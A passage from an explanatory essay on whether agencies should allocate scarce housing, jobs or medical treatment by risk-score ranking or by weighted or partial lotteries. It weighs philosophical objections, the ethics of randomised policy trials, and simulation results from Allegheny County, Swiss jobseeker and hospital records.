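Each term equals 1 if that decision-maker refuses the person, so the product equals 1 only if every decision-maker refuses them. The rate is the average of this product over everyone.

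Suppose three agencies each accept 25 per cent of the same applicants. If they share one ranking, the same 25 per cent get a place from all three agencies and the other 75 per cent get nothing. If each agency holds its own lottery with equal chances, the share who get nothing falls to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. The total number of places is unchanged, but about 42 per cent of applicants now get one place, 14 per cent get two and fewer than 2 per cent get three.

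An equal lottery spreads places widely but gives applicants with greater need no better chance of getting one. The table shows what would happen if three agencies, each with 30 places, considered the 100 applicants in the invented case and ran their draws independently.

| Share refused by all three agencies | Shared ranking | Equal lotteries | Weighted lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.8 | 0% | 34% | 15% |
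| Risk of 0.5 | 100% | 34% | 30% |
| Risk of 0.2 | 100% | 34% | 62% |
| All applicants | 70% | 34% | 38% |

The weighted lotteries reduce exclusion almost as much as the equal ones and leave far fewer high-risk people with nothing. But 15 per cent of those at the highest risk would still miss out three times, which would never happen under a shared ranking with correct scores.

Jain and colleagues ran simulations in which each decision-maker had a slightly different, imperfect estimate of everyone's claim. The weighted lottery substantially reduced exclusion in all five patterns of claims they tried, including one with mostly weak claims and another with mostly strong ones. When most people's claims were close to average and there were at least three decision-makers, even a partial lottery that lowered expected precision by about 2 per cent cut the exclusion rate by more than 20 per cent.

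These gains depend on how the agencies ranked applicants before. Three agencies with unrelated rankings already exclude 42 per cent of applicants, so equal lotteries would not lower that rate. Agencies that work together can exclude fewer people than any independent lottery would. If the three in the example agreed that nobody could have a second place until everyone had one, they would exclude only 25 per cent. Allegheny County's housing system is closer to this than to the job market, since one intake service runs the waiting lists and someone who has been housed no longer competes for the next vacancy. Randomising to prevent systemic exclusion makes more sense when separate organisations rely on the same score and cannot easily coordinate, or when different services all rank the same people first.

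### Advantages that build on each other

The same people can also lose repeatedly. Jain and colleagues use the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's term "patterned inequality" for cases in which one success makes the next more likely. For example, hospitals that allocate scarce treatment by life expectancy favour patients who are already healthier, partly because some of them had better insurance and care in the past. The treatment then improves their prospects further.

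The two kidney patients' figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose two people start with claims of 0.51 and 0.49 to some repeated benefit, and each win adds 0.1 to the winner's claim. Under ranking, the first person wins every time, and after three rounds the claims are 0.81 and 0.49. What began as a tiny difference now looks like a clear reason to prefer the first person. In a weighted lottery, the probability that the second person loses all three rounds is

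0.51 × (0.61 ÷ 1.10) × (0.71 ÷ 1.20) = 0.17.

So the second person has an 83 per cent chance of winning at least once, and whoever wins early gains an advantage through luck rather than a small initial difference. Advantages still accumulate under the lottery. Jain and colleagues claim only that it leaves fewer people with nothing, if winning brings a large enough benefit and many people start with similar claims.

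Ranking by risk often works against patterned inequality, because someone who gets housing or a job becomes less likely to be homeless or unemployed, so their score should fall and other people should move ahead of them. The danger is greater when agencies rank people by merit or expected benefit, as hospitals do when they favour patients with better chances of survival. Patterned inequality could still arise under ranking by risk if a model treats past use of services as a sign of need. Someone who found a bed in a shelter would then have a record that raised their score, while someone who slept in a car because the shelter was full might not.

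## The case against leaving scarce help to chance

An agency that holds a weighted lottery will sometimes serve someone with a weak claim and turn away someone with a strong one. In the invented case of 100 applicants for 30 places, the weighted lottery gives about six places to people with a risk of 0.2, while about 16 of the 30 people with a risk of 0.8 go without. Some philosophers think this is unfair to those 16 people. Some economists object specifically to lotteries held to gather evidence, because they think it is wrong to pass over people in known need to learn something.

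### Letting the strongest claim win

Fumagalli wrote *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (2021) after the first waves of COVID-19, when several countries had more patients than their intensive care units could treat. He compares lotteries with direct allocation, in which doctors rank patients by the strength of their claims and treat those at the top. He thinks doctors can usually find at least one ranking that is easier to justify than a lottery. He does not say which ranking they should use, and he accepts that a lottery is better than a racist ranking.

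Almost everyone accepts lotteries for breaking ties. Fumagalli argues that exact ties hardly ever happen, because patients differ in how ill they are and how likely they are to recover. Supporters of lotteries sometimes reply that everyone has a claim to life. Fumagalli answers that even when two people's lives are equally valuable, one may have a stronger claim to a particular ventilator because they need it more. An equal lottery would ignore that difference, and he does not think that shows equal respect.

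Ties may be more common in public services than in Fumagalli's hospital cases. Allegheny County's housing score has only ten levels, and about a tenth of applicants share the top one. Staff could separate some of them by comparing their underlying points, but a gap of a point or two might only reflect a missing record. Fumagalli accepts that officials sometimes cannot tell claims apart, but he says they could still choose in some way other than by chance.

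In his 2005 article *Fairness*, Hooker argues against weighted lotteries. He imagines one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give her a 999 in 1,000 chance. Hooker sees no reason to take even that small risk with her life. In a less extreme case, one person deserves something four times as much as another, so their chances would be 80 and 20 per cent. He thinks the person with the stronger claim should get it here too.

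The second case is more relevant to public services, since a risk of 0.8 is four times a risk of 0.2. It is also harder to dismiss, because two replies to the first case don't work against it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, points out that in the first case the medicine would do different things for the two people, and that a threat to someone's life might cancel the claim to save a finger instead of merely outweighing it.

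Hooker accepts lotteries when claims are equal, but he explains them more simply than Broome does. In his view, people with equal claims to a good should get equal shares of it. If they cannot divide it, or would lose too much by doing so, equal chances are the best substitute. This explains why a coin toss is fair when claims are tied, but implies nothing about unequal claims. It therefore weakens Broome's main argument for his theory, which was that nothing else explained the value of lotteries so well.

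Hooker also thinks fairness includes giving priority to people who are worse off. In his example, a disabled patient and a healthy one would each live another twenty years with a treatment that only one can have. If the disabled patient has had the harder life, fairness favours that patient, while total benefit may favour the other. A coin toss could settle the conflict, but fairness would not require it. On this view, if people at higher risk of homelessness are also worse off, ranking by risk may be the fair rule.

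### Whether a chance is a benefit

One defence of lotteries is that the losers at least had a chance. Fumagalli replies that a chance of a kidney is valuable only because it may lead to a kidney, so treating the chance as a separate benefit would count the same benefit twice.

Vredenburgh describes a case from the philosopher Tim Henning that supports him. A rescuer can save only you or one other person, and lets you choose between holding a fair lottery and saving whoever's name is on a slip of paper. You have some evidence that the name is yours. Henning thinks you should choose the slip, however small your advantage. If a fair lottery also had value for you in itself, you would first have to ask whether the advantage was large enough to make up for losing that value.

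*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) explains that arguments for utilitarianism and similar theories often rely on a principle called State Dominance. It implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however events turn out. If it is equally good for either of two patients to get a kidney, then tossing a coin for it is no better than picking one of them. Anyone who prefers the coin toss must either reject State Dominance or count fair treatment as part of the outcome.

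Bradley and Stefánsson find that few theories can plausibly accommodate the preference for tossing a coin over picking who gets help. The one that does best allows people to value chances for their own sake. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each values a 50% chance of getting it at 0.6 of a kidney. A coin toss then gives them 1.2 between them, compared with 1 if the hospital simply picks one. It is therefore coherent to treat a chance as a benefit. But an agency would need to know whether applicants for housing value their chances in this way before it accepted worse targeting on those grounds.

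A defender of lotteries can also avoid Fumagalli's point about double counting by adopting Piller's reading of Broome, on which a lottery is fair because of how it treats people, even though the losers receive nothing. Vredenburgh leans towards this kind of view, but Hooker's cases still apply to it.

### What an agency has to know

To rank people, an agency needs to know only whose claim is stronger, but to run a weighted lottery it must also know how much stronger. Fumagalli quotes two philosophers, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, who think it "almost impossible to calculate the weights". This is a problem for people who recommend lotteries on the grounds that claims are hard to compare. If officials cannot compare claims, they cannot set the weights, and if they give everyone an equal chance instead, they treat the claims as roughly equal without having shown that they are. Officials also remain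 responsible for who lives and who dies, because they chose to hold the lottery.

A weighted lottery can use risk scores as its weights only if the strength of each person's claim equals their risk. Suppose two people with risks of 0.8 and 0.2 apply for one place. If their claims equal their risks, their chances should be 80 and 20 per cent. If everyone eligible instead has a basic claim worth 1, and risk adds to it, their claims are 1.8 and 1.2, and their chances should be 60 and 40 per cent. Ranking puts the higher-risk person first in both cases.

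Vredenburgh replies that the weights can be rough. A patient whose claim is about twice as strong as another's should have about twice the chance. This is a fair answer for anyone who accepts that chances should reflect the strength of claims, because even badly estimated weights may come closer to that goal than giving one person the entire chance. It will be less satisfying to the applicant whose chance fell from 80 to 60 per cent because of a moral judgement that no data could confirm.

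The weights in a weighted lottery can also be biased, and Fumagalli notes that racist attitudes can influence them just as they can influence a ranking. This matters because some people favour lotteries as a way to avoid prejudice. An equal lottery prevents biased weighting but ignores need.

### Partial lotteries and uncertain scores

A partial lottery is the obvious answer to Hooker, because the woman who needs medicine to survive would get it without a draw. Fumagalli considers similar two-stage procedures. He objects that their supporters do not say how much screening is enough, or how close two claims must be for a lottery to be fairer than a ranking. These supporters would hold a lottery if the claims had strengths of 51 and 49, but not if they were 99 and 1, and they give no clear rule for the cases in between.

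This objection is weaker than it seems, because small and large differences are distinct even though the boundary between them is vague. Ranking also sets a cutoff wherever the places run out, and few people think that point has moral significance.

Fumagalli has a better reply about the close case. Saying that the patient at 49 deserves nearly half the chances assumes Broome's theory without arguing for it. If doctors can *reliably* tell that the other patient's claim is stronger, perhaps fairness requires them to act on it.

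Jain and colleagues doubt that a model can be so reliable. Fumagalli answers that decision-makers can often gather more information and need to identify only the main reasons that bear on a claim. Supporters of lotteries who think that unknown facts would outweigh the known ones should show that this is likely.

Simple arithmetic is on his side here. Suppose an agency compares pairs of applicants with similar scores, and the person with the higher score really does have the stronger claim in 60 of every 100 pairs. Ranking serves the stronger claim 60 times. A coin toss does so 50 times. A lottery that gives the higher scorer a 60 per cent chance does so

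100 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 52 times.

A ranking that is right more often than it is wrong will identify the stronger of two claims more often than a lottery will. As the ranking becomes less certain, choosing by lottery instead sacrifices fewer correct decisions. Over 100 decisions, a coin toss would give up 40 correct ones on average if the ranking were right 90 times, and 10 if it were right 60 times.

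*Fair by chance*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, proposes that each patient's chance of receiving a therapy should match her probability score, and openly accepts that the therapy may then not go to the people who would respond best. The uncertainty of scores therefore supports lotteries only if there is also a reason to care who bears the errors. Jain and colleagues have such a reason, since a fixed ranking can make the same mistake about the same person every year. That reason is weaker for an agency that decides only once or corrects its records between rounds.

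### People who never have a chance

Vredenburgh argues that decision thresholds, which turn a prediction into a yes or a no, can be unfair even if every score is correct. A bank that lends only to people with a credit score of at least 620 accepts someone at 621 and refuses someone at 619, though they may be equally likely to repay. Her main complaint is broader than such near misses, and is that a threshold is unfair unless everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none.

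She asks readers to imagine a country where many people have a non-fatal kidney disease that ranges from mild to severe. A transplant would greatly help someone with a moderate case. But kidneys are scarce, partly because the government has invested little in transplants, and every hospital gives priority to severe cases. The moderately ill patient has a real claim to a kidney but will never get one, however many times hospitals allocate them.

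Defenders of ranking reply that this patient should accept the rule because she would have supported it if she had been severely ill. Vredenburgh thinks this reply is most convincing for a single decision, such as Hooker's medicine case, and less convincing when the same person loses repeatedly.

She adds that the rule shutting this patient out is arbitrary. A society could justly have chosen different basic institutions, such as market socialism instead of an economy of widespread private ownership. Under the institutions it has, it could have graded the severity of kidney disease differently. The officials who apply a rule also have to turn vague terms into categories, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. For example, when Allegheny County added homelessness to its housing score, fewer women reached the top score, so some probably lost their priority although nothing in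 their lives had changed.

Vredenburgh compares the complaints people could make about each method. Under ranking, people with weaker claims can object that an arbitrary rule gives them no chance. People with the strongest claims can object to an equal lottery because public rules had led them to expect priority. A weighted lottery partly addresses both objections, so she concludes it is the fairest method.

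Her case is persuasive about people whose need is real but never extreme. A housing applicant with a steady risk of 0.5 could wait for years while people at 0.8 keep arriving. But her argument has gaps. Part of the kidney patient's complaint is about the government's failure to invest, and a lottery produces no extra kidneys. Whenever a moderately ill patient wins, a severely ill one goes without, and the severely ill patient's complaint may well be stronger.

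The argument from arbitrariness also justifies only something less than a full lottery. Suppose there are three reasonable ways to grade the disease. A patient who would come first under one of them can complain that officials happened to choose another, but a patient who ranks low under all three has no such complaint. Drawing lots among the three grading rules would answer the first patient's complaint and give the second patient no chance of help.

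Vredenburgh would go further, because she believes everyone has an equal claim to pursue their own life plan. That raises the question of why people with no musical training should not have a small chance of an orchestra job. One of her answers is that concern for overall welfare can justify leaving out people with very small claims, but an agency that does this introduces another cutoff.

An agency can also help people who keep missing out by raising their priority the longer they wait, instead of holding a draw. Fumagalli notes, however, that prioritising by waiting time can favour people who are better off.

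Vredenburgh treats fairness as one reason among others and does not expect to convert her critics. She thinks overall welfare may outweigh fairness when a group must choose someone for a dangerous mission, but that fairness matters more than efficiency when a city allocates kindergarten places. Housing for people at serious risk falls somewhere between these cases. Her argument justifies giving people in the middle of the list some chance, but it is a weak reason to take a place from someone who is almost certain to end up on the street.

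### Choosing arbitrarily without a lottery

Henning thinks that people who defend lotteries for breaking ties want only an unbiased choice. Officials could make one in other ways, such as by choosing the person whose name comes first alphabetically. Vredenburgh accepts this for equal claims, but she thinks that when claims differ, each person's chance should match the strength of their claim, which alphabetical order would achieve only by coincidence.

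Vredenburgh gives a similar answer to the argument that luck has already served as a lottery. Suppose a rescuer can save either three people stranded on one island or seven on another. Some philosophers think everyone already had a chance of being in the larger group, so a further draw would count chance twice. She replies that if some of the ten had stronger claims than others, the way they reached the islands would not have given those people better chances.

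This answer works only if chances should be proportional to claims, which Hooker denies. Vredenburgh may also concede too much about ties. Breaking a tie alphabetically does little harm once, but if every agency did it, an applicant called Young would lose nearly every tie. By Vredenburgh's own argument, Young would have a serious complaint against a rule that is both arbitrary and standardised. Drawing lots afresh for each tie avoids this problem.

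### Passing over known need to gather evidence

Wilder and Welle favour randomising because it lets agencies learn whether their services work, a reason that does not depend on any theory of claims. The economist Martin Ravallion is sceptical of this reason too. In *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, Ravallion (2020) criticises economists who treat randomised trials as the best method for every question. He distinguishes evaluations that leave a programme's usual rules alone from those that change who receives it. If the programme is acceptable, an evaluation that leaves its rules alone is acceptable too. A randomised trial almost always changes who receives help, because full-scale programmes almost never choose people by lottery. It may therefore help some people who do not need it and withhold help from others who do.

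Ravallion accepts that valuable knowledge can justify a trial, but he objects that researchers often assume their trials are justified without showing it. In one experiment in Delhi, researchers offered people a large reward for getting a driving licence quickly. Predictably, this led to bribes to officials and licences for people who could not drive. The experiment confirmed that corruption happens and has real effects, which Ravallion says nobody seriously doubted.

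He also answers Campbell's argument that shortages make randomisation fair. He agrees when an agency knows very little about who would benefit, but when it does know, he thinks it is "surely fairer to use that information". Agencies with risk scores might seem to have that information.

Ravallion writes as though knowing who is in need also means knowing who will benefit. The hospital patients in the Camden trial were plainly in need, yet the programme did not measurably reduce their readmissions. His objection applies fully only when an agency knows that its help works for the people it would pass over.

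### Equipoise

London (2020), in *Equipoise*, defines equipoise as uncertainty about the relative merits of a set of interventions, such as treatments for a disease or alternative public policies. In medicine, this principle means that doctors may assign patients by chance only if the expert community has no decisive reason to think one option is better, so nobody in the trial receives a treatment that experts know to be inferior.

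Ravallion says that researchers rarely apply this principle to social programmes and that funders may encourage the opposite. In 2018 the Arnold Foundation, an American charity, invited proposals for trials and preferred programmes with "highly-promising prior evidence" of large effects. Funders have good reason to avoid wasting money on hopeless ideas, but the more promising a programme is, the harder it is to justify withholding it from a control group.

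The philosopher Douglas MacKay has adapted equipoise, a principle from medical research, for governments. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), he compares what each group in a trial receives with the best proven policy that the government could morally and practically provide and sustain. Experts must either know that what the group receives is more effective than that policy or reasonably disagree about whether it is. A government that can afford a proven programme therefore cannot give one group nothing in order to test a new one. In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020), MacKay adds that random assignment distributes benefits as well as producing evidence, because it subjects people to different policies. In *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics*, Picchio argues that MacKay's version avoids difficulties that arise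 when economists borrow the medical principle directly.

Scarcity makes the policy version hard to apply. Allegheny County has far fewer vacancies than eligible households, so housing everyone is not an attainable policy, but housing those at highest risk is. If experts know that housing works for this group, a high-risk applicant who loses a draw gets less than the best attainable policy would have provided. The trial looks acceptable when compared with housing everyone, but much less so when compared with what that applicant would otherwise have received.

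Experts also have to agree on what makes one policy better than another. MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, asks whether a policy counts as superior if experts expect it to do better on one outcome but are uncertain about others. This question applies to supportive housing because the county has evidence of benefit for only homelessness, one of the four outcomes in its score. There may be equipoise if all four outcomes count, but not if homelessness alone decides the matter.

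### Do these trials leave anyone worse off?

The simplest defence of a trial is that it helps as many people as before. The World Bank's *Taking ethics seriously*, a direct reply to Ravallion, gives the strong example of a researcher who raises money for cash transfers that would not exist without her study. She makes some people richer and leaves the others no worse off, so it is hard to see whom she has wronged by choosing the recipients at random.

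This defence is weaker for a service that already exists. Under the illustrative rule, each of the 30 people at a risk of 0.8 has a 0.7 chance of a place, so on average nine of them miss out on a place that ranking by risk would have given them. The total number served is the same, but if the service works, those nine are worse off because of the study.

Another defence of randomising is that nobody knows in advance whether the people who miss out will be worse off. The Life You Can Save's *Are randomized poverty alleviation experiments ethical* notes that people feared giving cash to the poor would cause conflict and alcoholism until trials showed otherwise. It also argues that donors need to know how much better than nothing a programme is and what it costs, because a programme that works may still help fewer people than a cheaper alternative.

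When researchers ran a trial of the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of corrective lenses for students in rural China, critics objected that children who need glasses obviously benefit from them. In response, a post on the World Bank's development blog questioned whether the medical version of equipoise is the right standard for social policy. Uncertainty about value for money is a good reason to compare free glasses with another use of the same budget, but a weaker reason to leave some children without glasses. Ravallion similarly suggests giving the comparison group the next best option, since policymakers can usually do better than nothing.

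One successful trial does not always settle whether a service works. *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*, from 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations in developing countries, discusses programmes that succeeded in a small trial and that officials now want to expand. A small trial may show what a programme can do under ideal conditions, but experts can still reasonably disagree about what an ordinary agency will achieve with it.

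An agency can be certain that a service helps some applicants and uncertain whether it helps others. If earlier trials have shown that supportive housing helps people who have been homeless for years, the agency cannot justify a lottery among them by saying that nobody knows the average effect across all applicants. It could give those people places directly and randomise only among applicants for whom the effect is unknown.

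### When chances rise with need

Wilder and Welle's rules partly meet Ravallion's objection, because they use what the agency knows about need. Ravallion sees an ethical advantage in a related method, where researchers use existing knowledge to choose the kinds of people likely to gain and then randomise among them. But he warns that people on the ground often know more than the evaluator, and in that case he thinks "pleading ignorance seems a lame excuse". For example, a caseworker may know that an applicant with a middling score is about to lose the sofa she sleeps on, yet she may still miss out in the draw.

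An agency could answer him by letting staff place urgent cases directly, outside the draw. The trial would then provide no evidence about these people, but that matters little if nobody doubts that they need a home immediately and that the service will provide one.

Equipoise is also in some tension with giving people in greater need a better chance. If experts had no idea whether a service did more good than harm, people in need would have no reason to want a place, and an agency would have no reason to favour them. Wilder and Welle's floor on targeting makes most sense when officials think the service probably helps but are not sure. That is compatible with MacKay's test, which requires reasonable disagreement among experts but does not require each of them to be undecided.

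The expected harm from a trial then depends on how confident experts are that the service works. In the invented case, if the service cuts every risk by a quarter, a study of 830 applicants under the illustrative rule leads to about seven bad outcomes that ranking by risk would have prevented. If experts think the service is equally likely to have this effect or none, the expected number is about four. If they are 95 per cent sure it works, the expected number is about seven, and the trial is much less likely to change anyone's mind.

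Once the benefit is established for everyone in the draw, better chances for people in need no longer justify a lottery. If experts already know that housing removes each person's entire risk, the illustrative rule allows an average of 3.6 more people out of every 100 applicants to become homeless than ranking by risk would, and the agency learns nothing new about homelessness. The agency could still defend the lottery as fair to people with weaker claims, but it would have to make that case to the people at highest risk who lost.

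## How much targeting is lost by randomising

An agency that draws lots has to tell some people at high risk that they lost a place they would otherwise have had. Drawing lots is easier to defend if the agency still reaches nearly as many people in need. Researchers have estimated the loss in targeting by simulating different allocation rules on real records from Allegheny County, Switzerland and an American hospital.

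### Housing and jail records in Allegheny County

Wilder and Welle used two sets of county records. One covers 9,213 people who were eligible for public housing assistance before the county created a new housing programme. About 54 per cent of them made at least four emergency room visits within a year. The other covers 76,052 people who left jail, about 39 per cent of whom returned to jail within a year. They trained a model on part of the records to predict each outcome, and used the rest to simulate a service with places for 15, 30 or 45 per cent of people.

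They measured targeting utility as recall, the share of people headed for the bad outcome who would get a place. They measured how well each rule supports learning by the number of people a study would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the service's effect. In the main simulations, the service cut everyone's risk by a tenth. They compared each rule with a standard trial that fills the same number of places but gives everyone an equal chance of getting one.

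Rules that kept 90 per cent of the best possible utility needed roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many people as the standard trial. The earlier figure of less than twice as many applies to the better results in that range.

Ninety per cent is one point on a curve that gets much steeper as a rule approaches ranking by risk. The table shows how steep it can be in the invented case of 100 applicants for 30 places. The table assumes, as before, that the service cuts every risk by a quarter, and uses the best chances that Wilder and Welle's method finds for each level of utility.

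| Utility kept, compared with ranking | Chance at risks of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 | Applicants a study needs |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (equal lottery) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 520 |
| 85% | 0.73, 0.14, 0.10 | 830 |
| 90% | 0.82, 0.10, 0.06 | 1,160 |
| 95% | 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 | 2,170 |

Moving from an equal lottery to the 85 per cent rule recovers almost two-thirds of the lost targeting, but the study then needs about 310 more applicants. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent requires about 1,000 more. An agency that stays very close to its ranking may therefore wait years for the study's results.

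The loss depends on the choice of rule as well as the amount of randomness. Wilder and Welle tried two simpler rules, which set each person's chance in proportion to a power of their risk or to an exponential function of it. The simpler rules came close to the best possible result in only one of the six combinations of dataset and budget. In many of the others, at least one of the two rules needed a very large study to keep 90 per cent of the utility.

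In the invented case, a rule based on a power of the risk can also keep 90 per cent of the utility, but it gives people with a risk of 0.2 a less than 2 per cent chance of being selected. Each person selected from that group must then represent more than 50 people, and the study needs about 2,000 applicants instead of 1,160.

Even perfect knowledge of how much outcomes vary improved the rules' recall by only about half a per cent in the housing data and not noticeably in the jail data. An agency can therefore start with the cautious default assumption and lose little recall.

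The same study produces the most precise estimates for people near the cutoff, whose chances of receiving the service are closest to even. Evidence about people at very high or very low risk builds up to 1.5 times more slowly than evidence about the average.

The fairness condition for Black and White people had little disparity to correct in these data. Without it, the rules reached only a slightly larger share of Black people headed for a bad outcome than of White people headed for one.

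Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, including Wilder and Welle, extend the method to waiting lists in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026). In the system they study, a risk score places each applicant in a priority queue, and each vacancy goes to the person who has waited longest in the highest non-empty queue. They propose randomising which queue applicants join, giving those at higher risk a better chance of joining a high-priority queue.

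They tested this on the records of 2,317 people in a large American county, with places for half of them, and again found that an agency could keep utility high with a modest loss of precision. The loss was greater when they allowed for people applying at different times for reasons related to their needs, especially with many queues.

But Lee and colleagues included only people whose scores put them in the top three queues, because anyone lower had effectively no chance of housing. A lottery cannot lose much utility when everyone in the draw is a high priority. In one set of simulations, even a lottery that ignored risk kept more than 95 per cent of the utility.

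### Lotteries among Swiss jobseekers

The Swiss records allow a more direct test, because they show what happened to jobseekers who received no help. If there were places for a quarter of these jobseekers, an equal lottery would have a precision of about 44 per cent, because that share of them stayed unemployed for at least a year. Jain and colleagues found that ranking by risk achieved a precision of 63.3 per cent, averaged across three kinds of model.

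They then tested their partial lottery, which allocates half the places by lot among people near the cutoff. Precision fell by 0.8 percentage points, so for every 1,000 places the agency would reach about eight fewer people headed for long-term unemployment. Ranking is about 19 points more precise than an equal lottery, and the partial lottery loses only about 4 per cent of that advantage.

Drawing lots where versions of a model disagree usually lost even less targeting. The table compares this method with a draw near the cutoff that involves the same numbers of places and people.

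| Model | Share of places drawn by lot | Precision of ranking | Draw based on disagreement | Draw near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Single decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

One likely reason is that the votes of 11 versions contain more information than a single score. Someone selected by nine versions is probably a better choice than someone selected by two, even if one version ranks them equally.

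This advantage disappeared when places were scarcer and the model was unstable. With places for only a tenth of jobseekers, the decision trees disagreed so often that 97 per cent of the places went into the draw. Precision fell by 4.9 points, whereas a draw of the same size near the cutoff reduced it by 1.2 points. An agency would need to test the method on its own records before relying on it.

The lottery for outliers reduced precision a lot for the few places it allocated. With logistic regression, it allocated only 1.2 per cent of the places by lot but lowered precision by 0.4 points, so each of those places became about 33 percentage points less likely to go to someone headed for long-term unemployment. The equivalent figure for the draw based on disagreement was between one and two points. The difference arises because, in the lottery for outliers, those with high scores lose their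 places to outliers with any score.

Randomising can also reduce precision more when a model predicts well. Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with American census data, this time identifying people with high incomes. With places for a quarter of the people, selecting those ranked highest by a random forest gave a precision of 85.2 per cent. A draw based on disagreement lowered this by 0.7 points, and a draw of the same size near the cutoff lowered it by 3.6. With a single decision tree, the losses were 1.8 and 8.6 points. If scores separate people sharply, an applicant some way below the cutoff really is less likely to have the outcome, so giving that applicant a place lowers precision more.

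### Why a draw near the cutoff costs little

A lottery reduces targeting only when someone below the cutoff takes a place from someone above it. The loss is the difference between their risks, which is small if both are near the cutoff.

Suppose there are ten applicants at each percentage point of risk, and the agency draws lots among everyone within five points of the cutoff. One hundred people then compete for 50 places. About 25 places move from people above the cutoff to people below it, and the two groups differ in risk by five points on average. The agency therefore reaches 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 fewer people headed for a bad outcome.

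If the draw covers everyone within ten points, about 50 places move and the average difference is ten points, so the agency reaches five fewer people. Doubling the width of the draw quadruples the loss, because more places move and the average difference is larger. Jain and colleagues also found in simulations that larger draws reduced expected precision disproportionately.

This explains why a full weighted lottery loses so much more targeting. The next table compares three rules when risks follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, similar to one of the patterns Jain and colleagues simulated. The partial lottery is the same kind as in the Swiss test.

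| Share of applicants served | Ranking | Partial lottery | Full weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| 25% | 69% | 68% | 54% |
| 50% | 62% | 60% | 53% |

The full weighted lottery has a precision of 53 or 54 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent of an equal lottery. This is because someone with a risk of 0.7 has only 1.4 times the weight of someone with a risk of 0.5, and there are many more people near 0.5. The loss of precision relative to ranking grows as places become scarcer, from 9 percentage points when half the applicants get a place to 22 when a tenth do, because ranking gives the few places to the people at the top of the list, while the lottery still spreads them across the whole list.

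Scarcity doesn't have this effect on the partial lottery in the table, because the number of people in the draw falls along with the number of places. An agency that kept the draw the same size as the number of places fell would lose more targeting.

A small draw also does less for people whom every agency turns down. But in Jain and colleagues' simulations, the best small draws could cut systemic exclusion by more than a fifth while lowering expected precision by about 2 per cent.

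The partial lottery in the table would achieve less than this if three agencies used exactly the same ranking. If each agency had places for a quarter of applicants, the share refused by all three would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent, because the bottom 62.5 per cent would never enter a draw. Full weighted lotteries would reduce the share to about 43 per cent, but they would lower precision by 15 points, compared with about 1.4 for the partial lottery. The partial lottery therefore reduces exclusion more for each point of precision lost, but most of the people it leaves out have no chance at any agency.

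### Different selections that do equally well

An agency might also lose little by drawing lots because many different groups of people would have served its purpose equally well. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the existence of many selections with the same utility "allocation multiplicity", which is also the title of their paper. If 25 qualified people apply for 10 places, there are more than 3.2 million ways to fill every place with a qualified person.

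The number is still large when an agency makes mistakes. Suppose q of n applicants are qualified, and the agency fills k places with s qualified people and k − s unqualified ones. The number of selections that do exactly as well is

C(q, s) × C(n − q, k − s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With ten applicants, six of them qualified, and five places of which four go to qualified people, there are 15 × 4 = 60 equally good selections. With 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places of which 21 go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹.

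These numbers show that other selections would do as well as the model's list, so an applicant who was left out cannot conclude that including them would have made the result worse. But an agency is unlikely to find such a selection by chance. In the example with 100 applicants, only about one in 16,000 possible selections does exactly as well as the agency did, and a typical random selection includes 12 or 13 qualified people instead of 21. The agency could choose freely among the good selections only if it already knew who was qualified, and then it could fill every place correctly.

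*Allocation Multiplicity* examines what an agency can do without that knowledge. It uses partly synthetic records of primary care patients at a large American hospital, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues released after studying racial bias in a programme for patients with complex needs. A patient counts as qualified if they will have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. In one version the threshold is two, and 32 per cent of patients qualify. The paper reports 250 simulations for each setting, each with 1,000 patients.

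The researchers first tried to find different selections by training many models with nearly equal accuracy. The models varied in the information they used, the patients they learned from or details of the training process, but they chose very similar people. When the programme had places for a quarter of patients and 32 per cent were qualified, pairs of selections gave the same result for an average of at least 95 per cent of patients. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients were not selected by any model. Switching between models therefore gives most of the people left out no real chance.

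The researchers then used a single model and a small draw. The hospital gave three-quarters of the places directly to the patients with the highest scores. It allocated the rest by lottery among the next patients on the list, two for each place. Precision fell from 87.6 to 86.9 per cent. The loss was around 1 per cent across the main settings, but it reached about two points when half the patients got a place and 55 per cent were qualified.

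When the hospital drew lots for half the places instead of a quarter, the losses in those two settings rose to 4.2 and 5.4 points. As with the Swiss jobseekers, the smaller draw lost little targeting because it covered only a small share of the places.

The smaller draw also changed little about who got help. Two runs of it gave the same decision for 94 per cent of patients, compared with 80 per cent for two selections chosen at random from all the equally good selections. In this setting, the draw varied who got help only slightly more than the most varied set of models did, although *Allocation Multiplicity* describes the draw's fairness benefits as much larger than the loss in targeting.

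A lottery that includes everyone can lose less targeting than the full weighted lottery in the table above. The researchers also tried one with an S-shaped weighting, which raises the weights of patients above the cutoff and lowers those of patients below it. It lost at most about five and a half points in any setting, but it gave patients with low scores much smaller chances than they would have if their chances were proportional to their claims.

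### What the estimates assume about benefit

In Wilder and Welle's simulations, the same model both ranked people and determined how likely they were to have the bad outcome, so its scores always matched their true risk. Real scores contain errors, so a real ranking would probably reach fewer people who would have the bad outcome, and randomising would therefore lose less targeting.

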